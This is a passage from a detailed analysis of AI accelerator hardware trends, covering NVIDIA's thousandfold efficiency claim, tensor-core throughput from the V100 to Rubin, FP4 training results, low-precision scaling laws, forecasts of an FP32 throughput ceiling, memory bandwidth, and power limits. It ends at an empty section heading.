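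The factor of 16 for number format comes from two halvings, from 32 bits to 8, at four times each. Dally's reason is that the energy of a multiplication is proportional to the square of the number of bits, as StatNano (2023) reports. The third halving, to FP4, added only a factor of two. (In Singapore, Dally described it as "almost 4x", which would have made the total about 64 instead of his 32.)

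The split of the thousandfold gain between number format and chip design depends on the accounting method. The Next Platform counts a factor of 2 for each halving of precision, so it attributes only a factor of 4 to precision and a factor of 100 to instructions and architecture. Both methods attribute a combined factor of 400 to everything except the manufacturing process.

Sparsity is the least useful of the factors. To benefit from it, a developer has to set some of a model's weights to zero in the required pattern, then retrain the model to recover the lost accuracy. SemiAnalysis' *jensen math changes every year* says "no one uses" this pattern. Without sparsity, the gain over the decade was 500-fold.

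The small factor for the manufacturing process is misleading because Dally measured it by performance per watt. The main remaining benefit of shrinking transistors is that more circuits fit on a chip, and that measure leaves it out. The K20X had about 7 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion. NVIDIA could not have fitted the H100's tensor cores on the older chip, however well it had designed them.

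### Tensor throughput from V100 to Rubin

The generations since 2017 are a better test of design, because all their top datacenter GPUs have tensor cores. The table gives dense throughput in TFLOP/s. The Blackwell rates come from Dally's slides and the speed ratios in the NVFP4 report, and the Rubin rates come from NVIDIA. Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* gives the transistor counts of Blackwell and Rubin.

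| GPU | Transistors (billion) | FP16 | 8-bit | FP4 | FP16 per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 2017 | 21 | 125 | – | – | 5.9 |
| A100, 2020 | 54 | 312 | 624 (integers) | – | 5.8 |
| H100, 2022 | 80 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 12.4 |
| B200, 2024 | 208 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 12.0 |
| B300, 2025 | 208 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 12.0 |
| Rubin, 2026 | 336 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 11.9 |

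Measured in each GPU's fastest tensor format, throughput rose 280-fold in the nine years from the V100 to Rubin, or 87 percent a year. At 16 bits, the V100's only tensor format, it rose 32-fold, or 47 percent a year. The remaining factor of 8.75 came from moving to FP4, a change that Del Sozzo and colleagues think should not count towards a growth rate.

The 280-fold increase breaks down further:

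Throughput rises by a factor of 280 (2 × 8 × 2 × 8.75) with two dies instead of one, 8 times the transistors per die, twice the FP16 throughput per transistor, and a further factor of 8.75 from the shorter format.

The V100 die was already close to the reticle limit, so the factor of eight comes almost entirely from higher density. Shrinking transistors therefore contributed about as much as changing the number format, and far more than the threefold gain in Dally's list.

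New formats raised throughput by different amounts. FP8 doubled the H100's throughput, and FP4 doubled the B200's again, as expected from shorter numbers alone. On the B300, which has the same number of transistors as the B200, FP4 tripled throughput. Rubin's FP4 rate is 3.5 times the B200's with only 1.6 times the transistors, so throughput per transistor more than doubled in two years with no change of precision. Business Chief's *Jensen Huang's CES Spotlight* quotes Huang as saying that Rubin's performance leapt "even though we have 1.6 times the number of transistors".

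This is the best recent evidence for NVIDIA's view. But FP16 throughput per transistor has stayed flat since the H100, which suggests that much of the improvement came from devoting a larger share of the chip to the shortest formats. NVIDIA can keep doing this only until there is little silicon left to take from the other formats.

### Training large models in FP4

The higher throughput is useful only if models still work with such coarse numbers. Running a finished model in 4 bits is easier than training one, because training makes a very large number of small corrections to the model's weights, and rounding can erase a correction or push many of them in the same direction.

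*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes the first large public test. NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text), once mostly in FP4 and once in FP8. The FP4 run depended on four techniques:

- About 16 percent of the linear layers, the ones that do most of the matrix multiplication, stayed in BF16, a 16-bit format with the exponent range of FP32. Most of these layers were at the end of the network.
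- A transformation spread unusually large values over their neighbours. Otherwise one large value would set the scale for its whole block of 16 numbers, and the small ones would round to zero.
- The weights had the same rounded values when the model made a prediction and when the training program calculated corrections.
- The corrections were subject to random rounding. A value of 2.25, which lies between the FP4 values 2 and 3, becomes 3 a quarter of the time, so the errors average out.

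The FP4 run's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was less than 1 percent higher than the FP8 run's for most of the training and slightly more than 1.5 percent higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the FP4 model scored 62.58 percent and the FP8 model 62.62. The FP4 model did worse on coding, scoring 56.7 against 59.5, but the researchers suspect the difference is noise.

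NVIDIA then used the format for much larger models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) compares FP4 with BF16 on two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a model trained in FP4 that has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion for each token. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues tested an improved recipe in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (October 2026).

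| Study | Model | Comparison | Extra loss with FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion parameters | full FP8 run | under 1%, then just over 1.5% |
| *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* | 3 billion active parameters | BF16 run | under 1% |
| *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* | 8 billion active parameters | BF16 run | under 0.6% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | full BF16 run | under 1.2% |
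| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion parameters, 3 billion active | full BF16 run | under 0.81% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion parameters, 55 billion active | short BF16 branches | under 0.4% on average |

The gap is smallest for the largest model, Ultra, but that comparison is also the weakest. NVIDIA took the FP4 model at three points in its training, switched it to BF16 for 74 billion tokens and measured how far the loss fell, rather than training a second copy in BF16 from the start. Switching partway through can't recover everything the model might have learned in a full BF16 run.

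Higher precision late in training may not be worth the lost throughput. For the smaller *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA tested a switch to an 8-bit format after 19 trillion tokens. The loss improved, but scores on practical tasks didn't, so the company kept FP4 for the whole run.

FP4 is clearly usable for training large models, although NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, ran or co-wrote all these studies. No one in them has successfully trained a large model with FP4 alone. When Agrusa and colleagues put every linear layer of the 8-billion-parameter model in FP4, training failed after about 300 billion tokens, even with their improved recipe.

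The exceptions limit the gain in speed. Suppose 16 percent of the work stays in BF16 and the rest runs 8.75 times as fast, as on Rubin. The overall speedup is

1 ÷ (0.16 + 0.84 ÷ 8.75) = 3.9.

NVIDIA's researchers say the sensitive layers could use an 8-bit format instead, which would raise the result to 7.5. Attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, also stayed at higher precision, and both figures leave it out.

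### What the lost accuracy costs

A small increase in loss can be expensive to make up. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β.

E is the loss that remains however large the model is, and the other constants come from experiments. With the published constants, a model the size of NVIDIA's, with 12 billion parameters, should have a loss of 1.94, of which training can reduce only the 0.25 above E. A 1.5 percent increase in loss is 0.029, more than a tenth of that reducible part. Offsetting the increase would take about 1.5 times as many parameters and 1.5 times as many tokens, or 2.2 times the computation.

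FP4 is only two to three times as fast as FP8 on Blackwell, so a 1.5 percent loss would cancel most or all of the gain. At 0.4 percent, making up the loss takes about 1.2 times the computation, which leaves FP4 well ahead. These figures are rough because the constants come from other models and data, and the nearly equal test scores suggest that the practical loss is smaller.

Several research groups have added precision to the formula. *QuEST* (2025) replaces N with N × eff(P), where eff(P) is the share of parameters effectively still useful at P bits. A model with eff(P) = 0.5 performs like a full-precision model half its size. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a similar function that levels off near 1 as bits are added.

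A shorter format that makes the chip s times as fast is therefore worthwhile only if eff(P) falls by less than a factor of s. *Compression Scaling Laws* (2025) applies this test to models with both weights and activations (the values passed between layers) at low precision. If speed rises in proportion to the reduction in bits, formats below 4 bits are not worthwhile. If it rises with the square of that reduction, 2-bit formats still bring a noticeable improvement, but 1-bit formats are far from the best choice.

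The first assumption is closer to real hardware. FP4 runs twice as fast as FP8 on the B200 and Rubin, and three times as fast on the B300. An FP4 multiplier needs only four one-bit products, so shrinking it further would save little.

Other results put the best precision near 4 bits. In *QuEST*, 4 bits did slightly better than 3 bits and consistently better than higher precisions, although training remained stable even at 1 bit. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) puts the best value for money between 4 and 8 bits, and finds that too much training data can make a model trained at low precision worse.

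*Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), a theoretical study, reaches the more hopeful conclusion that low precision need not limit how far a model's error can fall, provided the model and its training grow together. But where the rounding takes place affects how fast the error falls, so with a shorter format each improvement can still require a larger increase in model size and training.

The models in QuEST had only 30 to 800 million parameters, so their stable 1-bit training is weak evidence that a leading AI company could train a large model that way. Agrusa and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had trained small models for short periods entirely in FP4, using nearly the same recipe that later failed at 8 billion parameters. They also found that the ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

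### How many halvings remain

Only two halvings of precision remain between FP4 and 1 bit. If each doubled throughput, together they would multiply it by four. FP16 throughput in NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs has grown 62 percent a year, and at that rate a fourfold gain takes less than three years. Even if each halving gave the theoretical maximum of a fourfold gain, throughput would grow by a factor of 16, equal to less than six years of growth at the same rate.

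Training would gain less because some layers need more precision. If a 2-bit format doubled Rubin's peak but 16 percent of the work stayed in BF16, training would be only 23 percent faster than with FP4. If those layers used FP8 instead, the gain would be 57 percent.

Dally is more optimistic. When asked in Singapore what would follow FP4, he said that NVIDIA could go "quite a bit less than four bits" and that some coding methods use less than one bit per symbol. He expects the next steps to be harder but sees "room for a bunch of doublings".

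This kind of coding works like file compression. It reduces the memory and bandwidth a model needs, which would speed up text generation, where the chip often waits for data. But the chip has to decompress the numbers before multiplying them, so peak throughput stays the same.

Dally's other proposals would make better use of the same bits. Cutting off rare extreme values leaves more of a 4-bit format's 16 patterns for the common small values, and he estimates that this makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6. He also favours logarithmic numbers, which store only an exponent with a fractional part. The chip multiplies two of them by adding their exponents. In his example, the worst rounding error is 9 percent, compared with 13 percent for a floating-point format of the same length. Addition becomes harder, but a chip can group the products by the fractional part of their exponents, add up each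 group and convert only the totals.

Such methods have worked before. The Next Platform reports that Dally once warned accuracy would "drop precipitously" if NVIDIA simply went from FP8 to FP4. Better scaling then made FP4 practical, so 4 bits may not be a firm limit either. But NVFP4 already uses 4.5 bits per number, including its scale factors, and smaller blocks would add more overhead.

### The accelerator wall

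Even without shorter numbers, NVIDIA could try to design better circuits. Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff of Princeton University argued in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019) that this source of growth also runs out. Using data sheets for thousands of chips, they estimated how much performance should have improved from better transistors alone, and credited the rest to specialisation. They concluded that specialised chips still depend heavily on transistors, because once engineers have found an efficient circuit for a task, they mostly gain speed by fitting more copies of it on a chip. Most of the gains would therefore end when the number of transistors on a chip stops growing.

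Later that year, Dally (2019) argued the opposite in *The Future of Computing*. He declared Moore's law dead but said specialised chips could keep improving in speed and performance per watt.

Tensor cores have since followed Fuchs and Wentzlaff's pattern at FP16. Throughput per transistor doubled once, with the H100, while the number of transistors per GPU grew 16-fold. At FP8 and FP4, Dally has the better case so far, since Rubin more than doubled the B200's throughput per transistor. The disagreement is therefore about how long NVIDIA can keep improving its low-precision circuits after it stops moving to shorter number formats.

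Slower shrinking makes that hard. At the 6 to 7 percent annual growth in TSMC's plans, transistors per die would increase about 1.8-fold over nine years, compared with eightfold between the V100 and Rubin. To match the past 32-fold gain at constant precision while staying at two dies, NVIDIA would have to raise throughput per transistor about 18-fold, compared with twofold between the V100 and Rubin.

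### Chips for one task and non-digital designs

A chip built for a single task can leave out the circuits a GPU needs for other work. For matrix multiplication, this saves less energy than it once did, because control takes only about a tenth of a modern GPU's energy. A specialised chip's advantage therefore has to come mainly from how it stores and moves data.

NVIDIA itself sells such a chip, in Groq 3 LPX racks that work alongside Rubin GPUs to generate text from very large models. NVIDIA projects up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for models with a trillion parameters. That figure is for a favourable workload and is measured in words generated, so it doesn't mean that the chips perform 35 times as many operations.

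Specialised chips also risk being poorly suited to later AI models. Dally gave the example of DeepSeek V3, which handled attention in a new way. He said a chip with the older method fixed in its circuits could not have run it well. GPUs also get faster after release as their software improves. According to Dally, better software made the H100 2.5 to 3 times as fast on a standard set of tests within six months. A new specialised chip therefore has to beat the GPUs and software available when it arrives, on models its designers may not have foreseen.

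Some researchers are pursuing larger gains with non-digital designs. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (Aifer, Belateche and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that let currents, voltages or random noise do part of the calculation. Analog circuits can tolerate some of the unpredictability that digital chips use energy to eliminate. They can also multiply two numbers with a handful of components, where a digital circuit may need tens to hundreds of transistors.

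Aifer and colleagues, several of whom work for a company in this field, suggest comparing a new chip with the best digital hardware on both running time and energy, since designers can trade one for the other. They also stress that a fast circuit helps only with the steps it can perform. If those steps took a fraction x of the original running time, the speedup can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − x). A tenfold speedup therefore requires the new chip to take over steps that made up at least 90 percent of the running time, even if it performs them instantly.

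Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* that the savings could come from replacing the thousands of switching events in one digital multiply-and-add with a few movements of charge in an analog circuit. But that would require transistors optimised for different properties, such as a smooth response instead of a clean switch between on and off. They say throughput and software still favour GPUs and similar digital chips for training large models.

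IBM's HERMES, an analog research chip that multiplies numbers inside its memory, is more energy-efficient than the H100 but needs far more chip area for the same throughput. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) lists it at 63 trillion operations per second, and 9.8 trillion per watt, in its less precise mode. The paper's figure of 5.7 trillion per watt for the H100 assumes sparsity. The dense rate is 2.8 trillion, which makes HERMES about 3.5 times as efficient. Matching one H100's dense throughput would take 31 HERMES chips with a combined area of about 4,500 square millimetres, more than five times the H100's.

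Some of that difference is due to HERMES's older 14 nm process. But in its more precise mode, the chip is only a quarter as fast, and its efficiency falls slightly below the H100's dense rate. Katti and colleagues consider it unlikely that datacenters will soon install chips of this type beside NVIDIA's GPUs, and expect them to be used first in robots and sensors.

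## Whether new chips are approaching the predicted FP32 ceiling and core limit

Epoch AI predicted that FP32 throughput on ordinary GPU cores would reach a ceiling of 100 to 1,000 TFLOP/s between 2027 and 2035. AMD's newest GPU delivers 315 TFLOP/s, about halfway through that range on a logarithmic scale. The earliest predicted date is still ahead, so it is too soon to say whether a plateau is coming. But GPUs released since 2022 already cast doubt on the forecast's assumption that designers would keep using extra transistors to add ordinary cores, because NVIDIA has largely stopped doing so in its datacenter GPUs.

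### FP32 throughput since 2020

AMD and NVIDIA count cores differently. AMD's data sheet for the MI300X lists 19,456 "stream processors" running at 2.1 GHz. If each performed one multiply-and-add step (two operations) per clock cycle, they would deliver 82 TFLOP/s, half of the 163 TFLOP/s AMD advertises, so each must perform two steps per cycle. The table below counts units that perform one step per cycle, which for NVIDIA are the CUDA cores.

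AMD's MI455X has 65,536 FP32 units, based on Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* (2026). The chip has 256 blocks of arithmetic circuits, each of which can perform 256 FP32 multiply-and-add steps per cycle. At 2.4 GHz, the units deliver the advertised 315 TFLOP/s.

NVIDIA groups its cores into blocks called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). It lists 224 SMs for Rubin but no core count, so the table assumes 128 cores per SM, as in the H100. The other figures come from the manufacturers, except for the B200's core count (Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell GPU Architecture Official*), the RTX 5090's core count and throughput (HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture GPUs List*), and the MI355X's transistor count (Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X AI GPUs*).

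| GPU | Compute dies | Transistors (billion) | FP32 cores | Transistors per core (million) | FP32 TFLOP/s | TFLOP/s per die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 2020 | 1 | 54 | 6,912 | 7.8 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| H100, 2022 | 1 | 80 | 16,896 | 4.7 | 67 | 67 |
| AMD MI300X, 2023 | 8 | 153 | 38,912 | 3.9 | 163 | 20 |
| B200, 2024 | 2 | 208 | 20,480 | 10.2 | 80 | 40 |
| RTX 5090, 2025 | 1 | 92 | 21,760 | 4.2 | 105 | 105 |
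| RTX PRO 6000, 2025 | 1 | 92 | 24,064 | 3.8 | 126 | 126 |
| AMD MI355X, 2025 | 8 | 185 | 32,768 | 5.6 | 157 | 20 |
| Rubin, 2026 | 2 | 336 | 28,672 | 11.7 | 130 | 65 |
| AMD MI455X, 2026 | 8 | 320 | 65,536 | 4.9 | 315 | 39 |

Six of the nine GPUs exceed 100 TFLOP/s, and the MI300X did so only a year after the forecast. This rules out the lowest part of the predicted range, at least for a whole package. AMD's compute dies are much smaller than NVIDIA's, so the per-die column is useful only for comparing chips from the same company.

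The pace also differs between the companies. In Epoch AI's trend, the throughput of the best GPUs doubled every 2.69 years. AMD nearly matches that trend, with throughput almost doubling between the MI300X in December 2023 and the MI455X in July 2026, a doubling time of about 2.8 years. NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs went from 67 to 130 TFLOP/s in four years, a doubling time of 4.2 years, and needed an extra die to reach that throughput.

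The new chips can also be used to check the equation that converts cores and process size into throughput. It gives 61 TFLOP/s for the B200, 65 for the RTX 5090, 94 for Rubin and 236 for the MI455X. All four estimates are too low, by 23 to 38 percent, mainly because clock speeds are higher than the equation implies. If the same error applied at the ceiling, the true ceiling would be 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as predicted, a small difference compared with the predicted range, which spans a factor of ten.

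### Physical limit or design choice

A single Rubin die is slightly slower at FP32 than the 2022 H100, even though it has more than twice as many transistors. It has 15 percent fewer ordinary cores, but its clock is about 15 percent faster, which nearly makes up the difference. Taken alone, these figures suggest that FP32 performance per die has leveled off earlier than predicted.

NVIDIA's graphics chips show that it isn't a physical limit. The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, uses a more complete version of the RTX 5090's chip. According to NVIDIA, TSMC makes it on the same 4N process as the H100, and its die is smaller, at 750 square millimetres compared with 814. It delivers 126 TFLOP/s, nearly twice as much as the H100 and almost as much as both Rubin dies together. The gain over the H100 comes from 42 percent more cores and a 32 percent faster clock.

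NVIDIA made room for those cores by leaving out other circuits. The graphics chip performs FP64 arithmetic at a sixty-fourth of its FP32 rate, or 2 TFLOP/s, compared with 34 TFLOP/s on the H100. The graphics chip's tensor cores are also about half as fast as the H100's at FP16. The room didn't come from a smaller cache, because the graphics chip has 128 MB of shared cache and the H100 has 50 MB.

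NVIDIA made the opposite choice for its datacenter Blackwell chips. The B200 uses a close relative of the H100's process, but FP32 throughput per die fell from 67 to 40 TFLOP/s. NVIDIA (2025) nevertheless advertised that Blackwell has four times as many TFLOP/s per unit of area as the H100's generation. The claim appears to compare Blackwell's FP4 tensor-core throughput with the earlier generation's FP8 throughput, a rise from about 2,000 to 7,500 TFLOP/s per die.

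AMD's MI455X is even stronger evidence against a physical limit. It has slightly fewer transistors than Rubin but 2.4 times the FP32 throughput. AMD also lists dense tensor rates of 5 PFLOP/s at FP16 and 40 at FP4, compared with the 4 and 35 that NVIDIA lists for Rubin. AMD gave up FP64 throughput, which fell to 5 TFLOP/s from the 79 it listed for the MI355X.

Ordinary cores and tensor cores still have to share the chip's area, but AMD's design suggests that the trade-off is milder than NVIDIA's chips imply. This may be partly because AMD's "packed" instructions apply one command to two pairs of numbers, which adds arithmetic without adding as much control circuitry. Programs reach the full rate only when they can group their numbers this way.

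Smaller transistors contributed too. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* attributes much of the MI455X's improvement to its 72 percent increase in transistor count, which TSMC's 2 nm process helped make possible. AMD would have found it much harder to double FP32 throughput without the extra transistors.

### Transistors per core

In Epoch AI's model, the last growth comes after transistors stop shrinking, when designers simplify each core and sharply reduce its transistor count, to about 1.35 million.

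The number of transistors per core in NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs has risen from 4.1 million in the V100 of 2017 to 11.7 million in Rubin. The *H100 white paper* lists 21.1 billion transistors and 5,120 cores for the V100. The H100 interrupted the rise because NVIDIA doubled the number of FP32 cores in each SM from 64 to 128. The B200's ratio could be higher than the table shows, since the listed core count may include cores that NVIDIA switches off in the GPUs it sells.

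Rubin has close to 12 million transistors per core, about the same as the highest ratio among the GPUs that developers had used for leading machine-learning experiments by 2022. To reach the predicted minimum, NVIDIA would have to divide Rubin's transistors among about 249,000 cores, nearly nine times as many as the chip has.

Between the H100 and Rubin, NVIDIA added 256 billion transistors but only about 11,800 ordinary cores. At the H100's ratio of transistors per core, those cores would account for 56 billion transistors. The other 200 billion went into larger tensor cores and other parts of the chip. With the RTX PRO 6000's ratio, Rubin would have about 88,000 cores and reach nearly 400 TFLOP/s at FP32 at its present clock speed. This calculation ignores the power and cooling such a chip would need.

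The pattern is different in graphics chips. NVIDIA made two successive workstation cards, the RTX 6000 Ada and the RTX PRO 6000, on the same process with almost the same transistor density, yet FP32 throughput rose 38 percent, from 91 to 126 TFLOP/s. The die grew by 23 percent, the clock got slightly faster, and the number of transistors per core fell from 4.2 to 3.8 million.

This is a small example of what Epoch AI expects after shrinking ends. It supports the mechanism, but transistors per core fell by only 9 percent, and reaching 1.35 million would take a roughly threefold fall. In datacenter GPUs, by contrast, transistors per core doubled from the H100 to the B200, while transistor density rose by roughly a quarter. The predicted response to the end of shrinking therefore depends on whether customers want ordinary FP32 arithmetic, which AI companies have little demand for.

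### Memory bandwidth

Even with unlimited space on the chip, designers would stop adding cores once memory could not supply them with data fast enough. For example, when a GPU adds two long lists of FP32 numbers, it reads two 4-byte numbers and writes one for each addition, so it moves 12 bytes per operation. Rubin's memory delivers 19.2 trillion bytes per second, enough for 1.6 TFLOP/s. Almost 99 percent of the chip's ordinary FP32 capacity would sit idle, and more cores would not make the program faster.

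Over the long run, GPU memory has improved more slowly than throughput. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.29 to 3.41 years, while FP16 throughput doubled every 1.43 years. At those rates, bandwidth grows about eightfold in a decade and throughput about 127-fold. A program would then have to perform roughly 16 times as many operations on each byte to keep the chip equally busy.

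The latest GPUs depart from this trend. The H100 shipped with a bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second, a little above the 3 trillion in the preliminary specifications from NVIDIA (2022). Rubin has 5.7 times as much, although the long-run trend would have given only about 2.3 times over four years. The table shows how much arithmetic each chip must do on the data it fetches to reach its dense peak:

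| GPU and format | Peak (TFLOP/s) | FLOP per byte | FLOP per number fetched |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP32 on ordinary cores | 67 | 20 | 80 |
| H100, FP16 | 989 | 295 | 590 |
| H100, FP8 | 1,979 | 591 | 591 |
| Rubin, FP32 on ordinary cores | 130 | 7 | 27 |
| Rubin, FP16 | 4,000 | 208 | 417 |
| Rubin, NVFP4 | 35,000 | 1,823 | 1,025 |

Between the H100 and Rubin, memory bandwidth grew faster than throughput at a fixed precision. The number of operations per byte needed to keep the chip fully used fell from 295 to 208 for FP16, and by two thirds for ordinary FP32. A shortage of bandwidth therefore can't explain why NVIDIA added so few ordinary cores.

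At each chip's lowest precision, the requirement per byte tripled, but the requirement per number rose by a factor of only 1.7. The per-byte figure overstates the problem because a byte holds more of the shorter numbers, with each NVFP4 number taking 4.5 bits including scale factors. Shorter formats save bandwidth as well as silicon, but Rubin's tensor cores have sped up by more than the bandwidth saving.

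Much of the new bandwidth came from changes that manufacturers can't repeat every generation. HBM4, the memory in Rubin and the MI455X, has a connection to each stack that is twice as wide as in the previous type. The number of stacks per package has also grown, from five on the H100 to 12 on the MI455X. Further growth of this kind depends on larger packages, which have already proved difficult to make. NVIDIA has also lowered its bandwidth figure for Rubin, from up to 22 trillion bytes per second in its descriptions of the architecture earlier in 2026 to 19.2 trillion on its specification page by November.

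NVIDIA cites memory bandwidth as a reason to limit the number of arithmetic units. It says a balanced GPU needs enough FP64 circuits to use all the available bandwidth, and that more would be wasted in programs that don't consist mainly of matrix multiplication. Rubin performs 33 TFLOP/s of ordinary FP64 arithmetic, slightly less than the H100, although its bandwidth is far higher. NVIDIA gives this explanation only for FP64, but limited bandwidth would also be a reason not to add FP32 cores, well before the cores reached a minimum size.

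### Data movement and dividing the work

Data also has to travel across the chip. The MI455X divides its shared cache into two halves of 96 MB, each serving half the cores. According to Chips and Cheese, the two halves together can deliver 54 trillion bytes per second to the cores, but the link between them carries only about 14 trillion in both directions combined. Earlier AMD chips let a core read data cached on another part of the package, but AMD removed that ability, partly to make it easier to coordinate work across dies. Data that both halves need is now stored in both, so the second half doesn't double the useful cache.

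Epoch AI's forecast assumes that designers can increase the number of cores by at least a few orders of magnitude without losing performance. Epoch wasn't sure of this, because programs would have to split into ever more parallel pieces. NVIDIA had already run into this difficulty with the H100. GPU programs used to divide their work into blocks that each ran on a single streaming multiprocessor (SM), but NVIDIA found that this didn't give the best efficiency on GPUs with more than 100 SMs. The H100 therefore lets groups of nearby SMs work together and read each other's local memory directly.

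Matrix multiplication is unusually easy to split into parallel work, but a larger GPU can still be harder to keep busy. For example, if a program computes a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and gives each SM one tile of 128 by 256 entries at a time, there are 512 tiles to compute. The H100's 132 SMs finish them in four rounds and are busy 97 percent of the time. Rubin's 224 SMs finish them in three rounds but are busy only 76 percent of the time.

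Smaller tiles would spread the work more evenly. With tiles of 128 by 128, Rubin's SMs would be busy 91 percent of the time. But each number an SM fetched would take part in only 64 multiplications instead of 85. The program would then need to move a third more data, so using more cores efficiently would make the memory problem worse.

NVIDIA's recent designs make each SM more powerful, which avoids some of the need to split work into smaller pieces. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of many products, and NVIDIA doubled the number of products that a Rubin tensor core sums in one step. This doubles throughput per clock cycle without dividing the result further. It also helps when a developer spreads a model over many GPUs, because each GPU then gets a smaller part of the result while the sums stay long.

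AI chips are unlikely to reach the forecast's core limit. A GPU with 249,000 minimal cores would be harder to program and supply with data than one with fewer cores and larger tensor circuits. Designers will probably stop adding ordinary cores well before the cores become too small to work, because additional ones will no longer be useful enough.

### Evidence to look for by 2030

The forecast's median date for the final plateau is 2033, so chips released by 2030 will allow only a partial test of it. Rising FP32 throughput in 2030 would be consistent with the forecast.

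Large graphics chips are a better test than datacenter GPUs because NVIDIA still designs them for high FP32 throughput. The RTX PRO 6000's die delivers 126 TFLOP/s. A die of the same size on TSMC's planned A14 process, with the same clock speed and number of transistors per core, would reach about 210 TFLOP/s. If throughput instead followed the forecast's trend for the best GPUs, doubling every 2.69 years from 2025, it would reach about 460 TFLOP/s by 2030.

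| Best full-size graphics die in 2030 | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| about 130 TFLOP/s | FP32 throughput per die has stopped growing, earlier than predicted |
| about 210 TFLOP/s | density is rising at the slow pace TSMC has announced |
| about 460 TFLOP/s | growth per die has continued at its historical pace |

A result near 130 would be strong evidence of a plateau only if the die was still full size and made on a new process. Otherwise, NVIDIA might have made a smaller, cheaper chip or given more of the silicon to tensor cores. The number of transistors per core would help distinguish these cases. If density stalled and the ratio fell towards 1 or 2 million, designers would be doing what Epoch AI predicted. If FP32 throughput stalled while the ratio stayed near 12 million, NVIDIA would have chosen to use its transistors for something else.

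A package above 1,000 TFLOP/s would exceed the predicted range. To reach that speed by mid-2030, AMD would have to improve on the MI455X by about 33 percent a year. Epoch AI cites a 2022 projection by Intel that chips would reach it around 2030. But a company could also reach it by joining more dies, which would refute the ceiling as stated without showing that transistors had kept shrinking.

None of these FP32 results would be enough to show whether AI throughput is nearing a limit. Rubin's ordinary FP32 throughput is 0.4 percent of its dense FP4 throughput. Even programs that need FP32 accuracy can increasingly use tensor cores, by combining several lower-precision calculations. NVIDIA lists 400 TFLOP/s for FP32 matrix multiplication done this way on Rubin, three times the rate of its ordinary cores.

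AI throughput still depends on the rest of the chip, because tensor cores can only multiply matrices. The attention step in a language model also needs exponentials, which other circuits calculate. NVIDIA found that these circuits could limit the benefit of faster tensor cores, so Rubin's SMs compute exponentials two to four times as fast as those of the first Blackwell GPUs. The FP32 figure doesn't include this speedup either, because exponentials run on a separate type of circuit.

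Dense FP16 throughput per full-size die would be a more useful measure for AI, because neither shorter number formats nor extra dies in a package can inflate it. It rose from 989 TFLOP/s for the H100 to 1,250 for the B200 and 2,000 for Rubin, or 19 percent a year since 2022, while FP32 throughput per die fell slightly. If it stayed near 2,000 TFLOP/s for two more generations despite new processes, that would be much better evidence of a plateau in AI chips than any FP32 figure. FP16 throughput could also stall because NVIDIA moved silicon from FP16 to FP4, so both formats would have to stall together to indicate a plateau.

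## How much energy efficiency is left

Extra cores and tensor circuits are useful only if a chip maker can power and cool them. Physics seems to allow a few hundred times as many operations per joule as today's GPUs achieve, so that limit should not stop progress by 2030. But reaching it would take much lower voltages and much smaller transistors, and the industry expects only small reductions in either. At a fixed 16-bit precision, the efficiency of NVIDIA's main AI chip has risen only 5 to 12 percent a year since 2022.

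### Why heat can bind before size does

Switching a transistor takes energy roughly equal to capacitance × voltage². According to Mamaluy and colleagues, voltage has effectively stopped falling, so new processes save energy mainly by reducing capacitance.

If a new process shrinks every dimension by a factor of 1.4 at constant voltage, each switch takes 29 percent less energy, but twice as many transistors fit in the same area. So at the same clock speed, every square millimetre produces 40 percent more heat. TSMC's planned A14 process avoids this problem because its power saving outweighs its modest gain in density.

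Sun and colleagues saw early signs in 2019 that heat was becoming a constraint. The first 7 nm GPUs produced more heat per square millimetre than 98 percent of GPUs made on other processes, although there were only eight of them. Power ratings had also stopped rising after 2012, at about 300 watts, which was near the limit of cooling systems at the time.

AI chips have since gone far beyond 300 watts. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the power rating of NVIDIA's best datacenter GPU rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025. That is an increase of 11 percent a year, though their trend line through the best GPU of each year rises only 8.6 percent a year. Rubin's rating is higher still, but sources give different figures. A June 2026 datasheet from NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts per GPU in its performance comparisons. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives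 2,300 watts, after an increase that allowed faster clocks and memory. A company blog post, Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown*, lists both as power settings of the same chip, which would explain the difference.

NVIDIA's plan for a large site fits the lower power setting better. The plan has 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2,500 watts per GPU for everything on the site. If each GPU drew 2,300 watts, only 200 watts per GPU would remain for other processors, networking and cooling, which is too little.

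### Rubin compared with the H100

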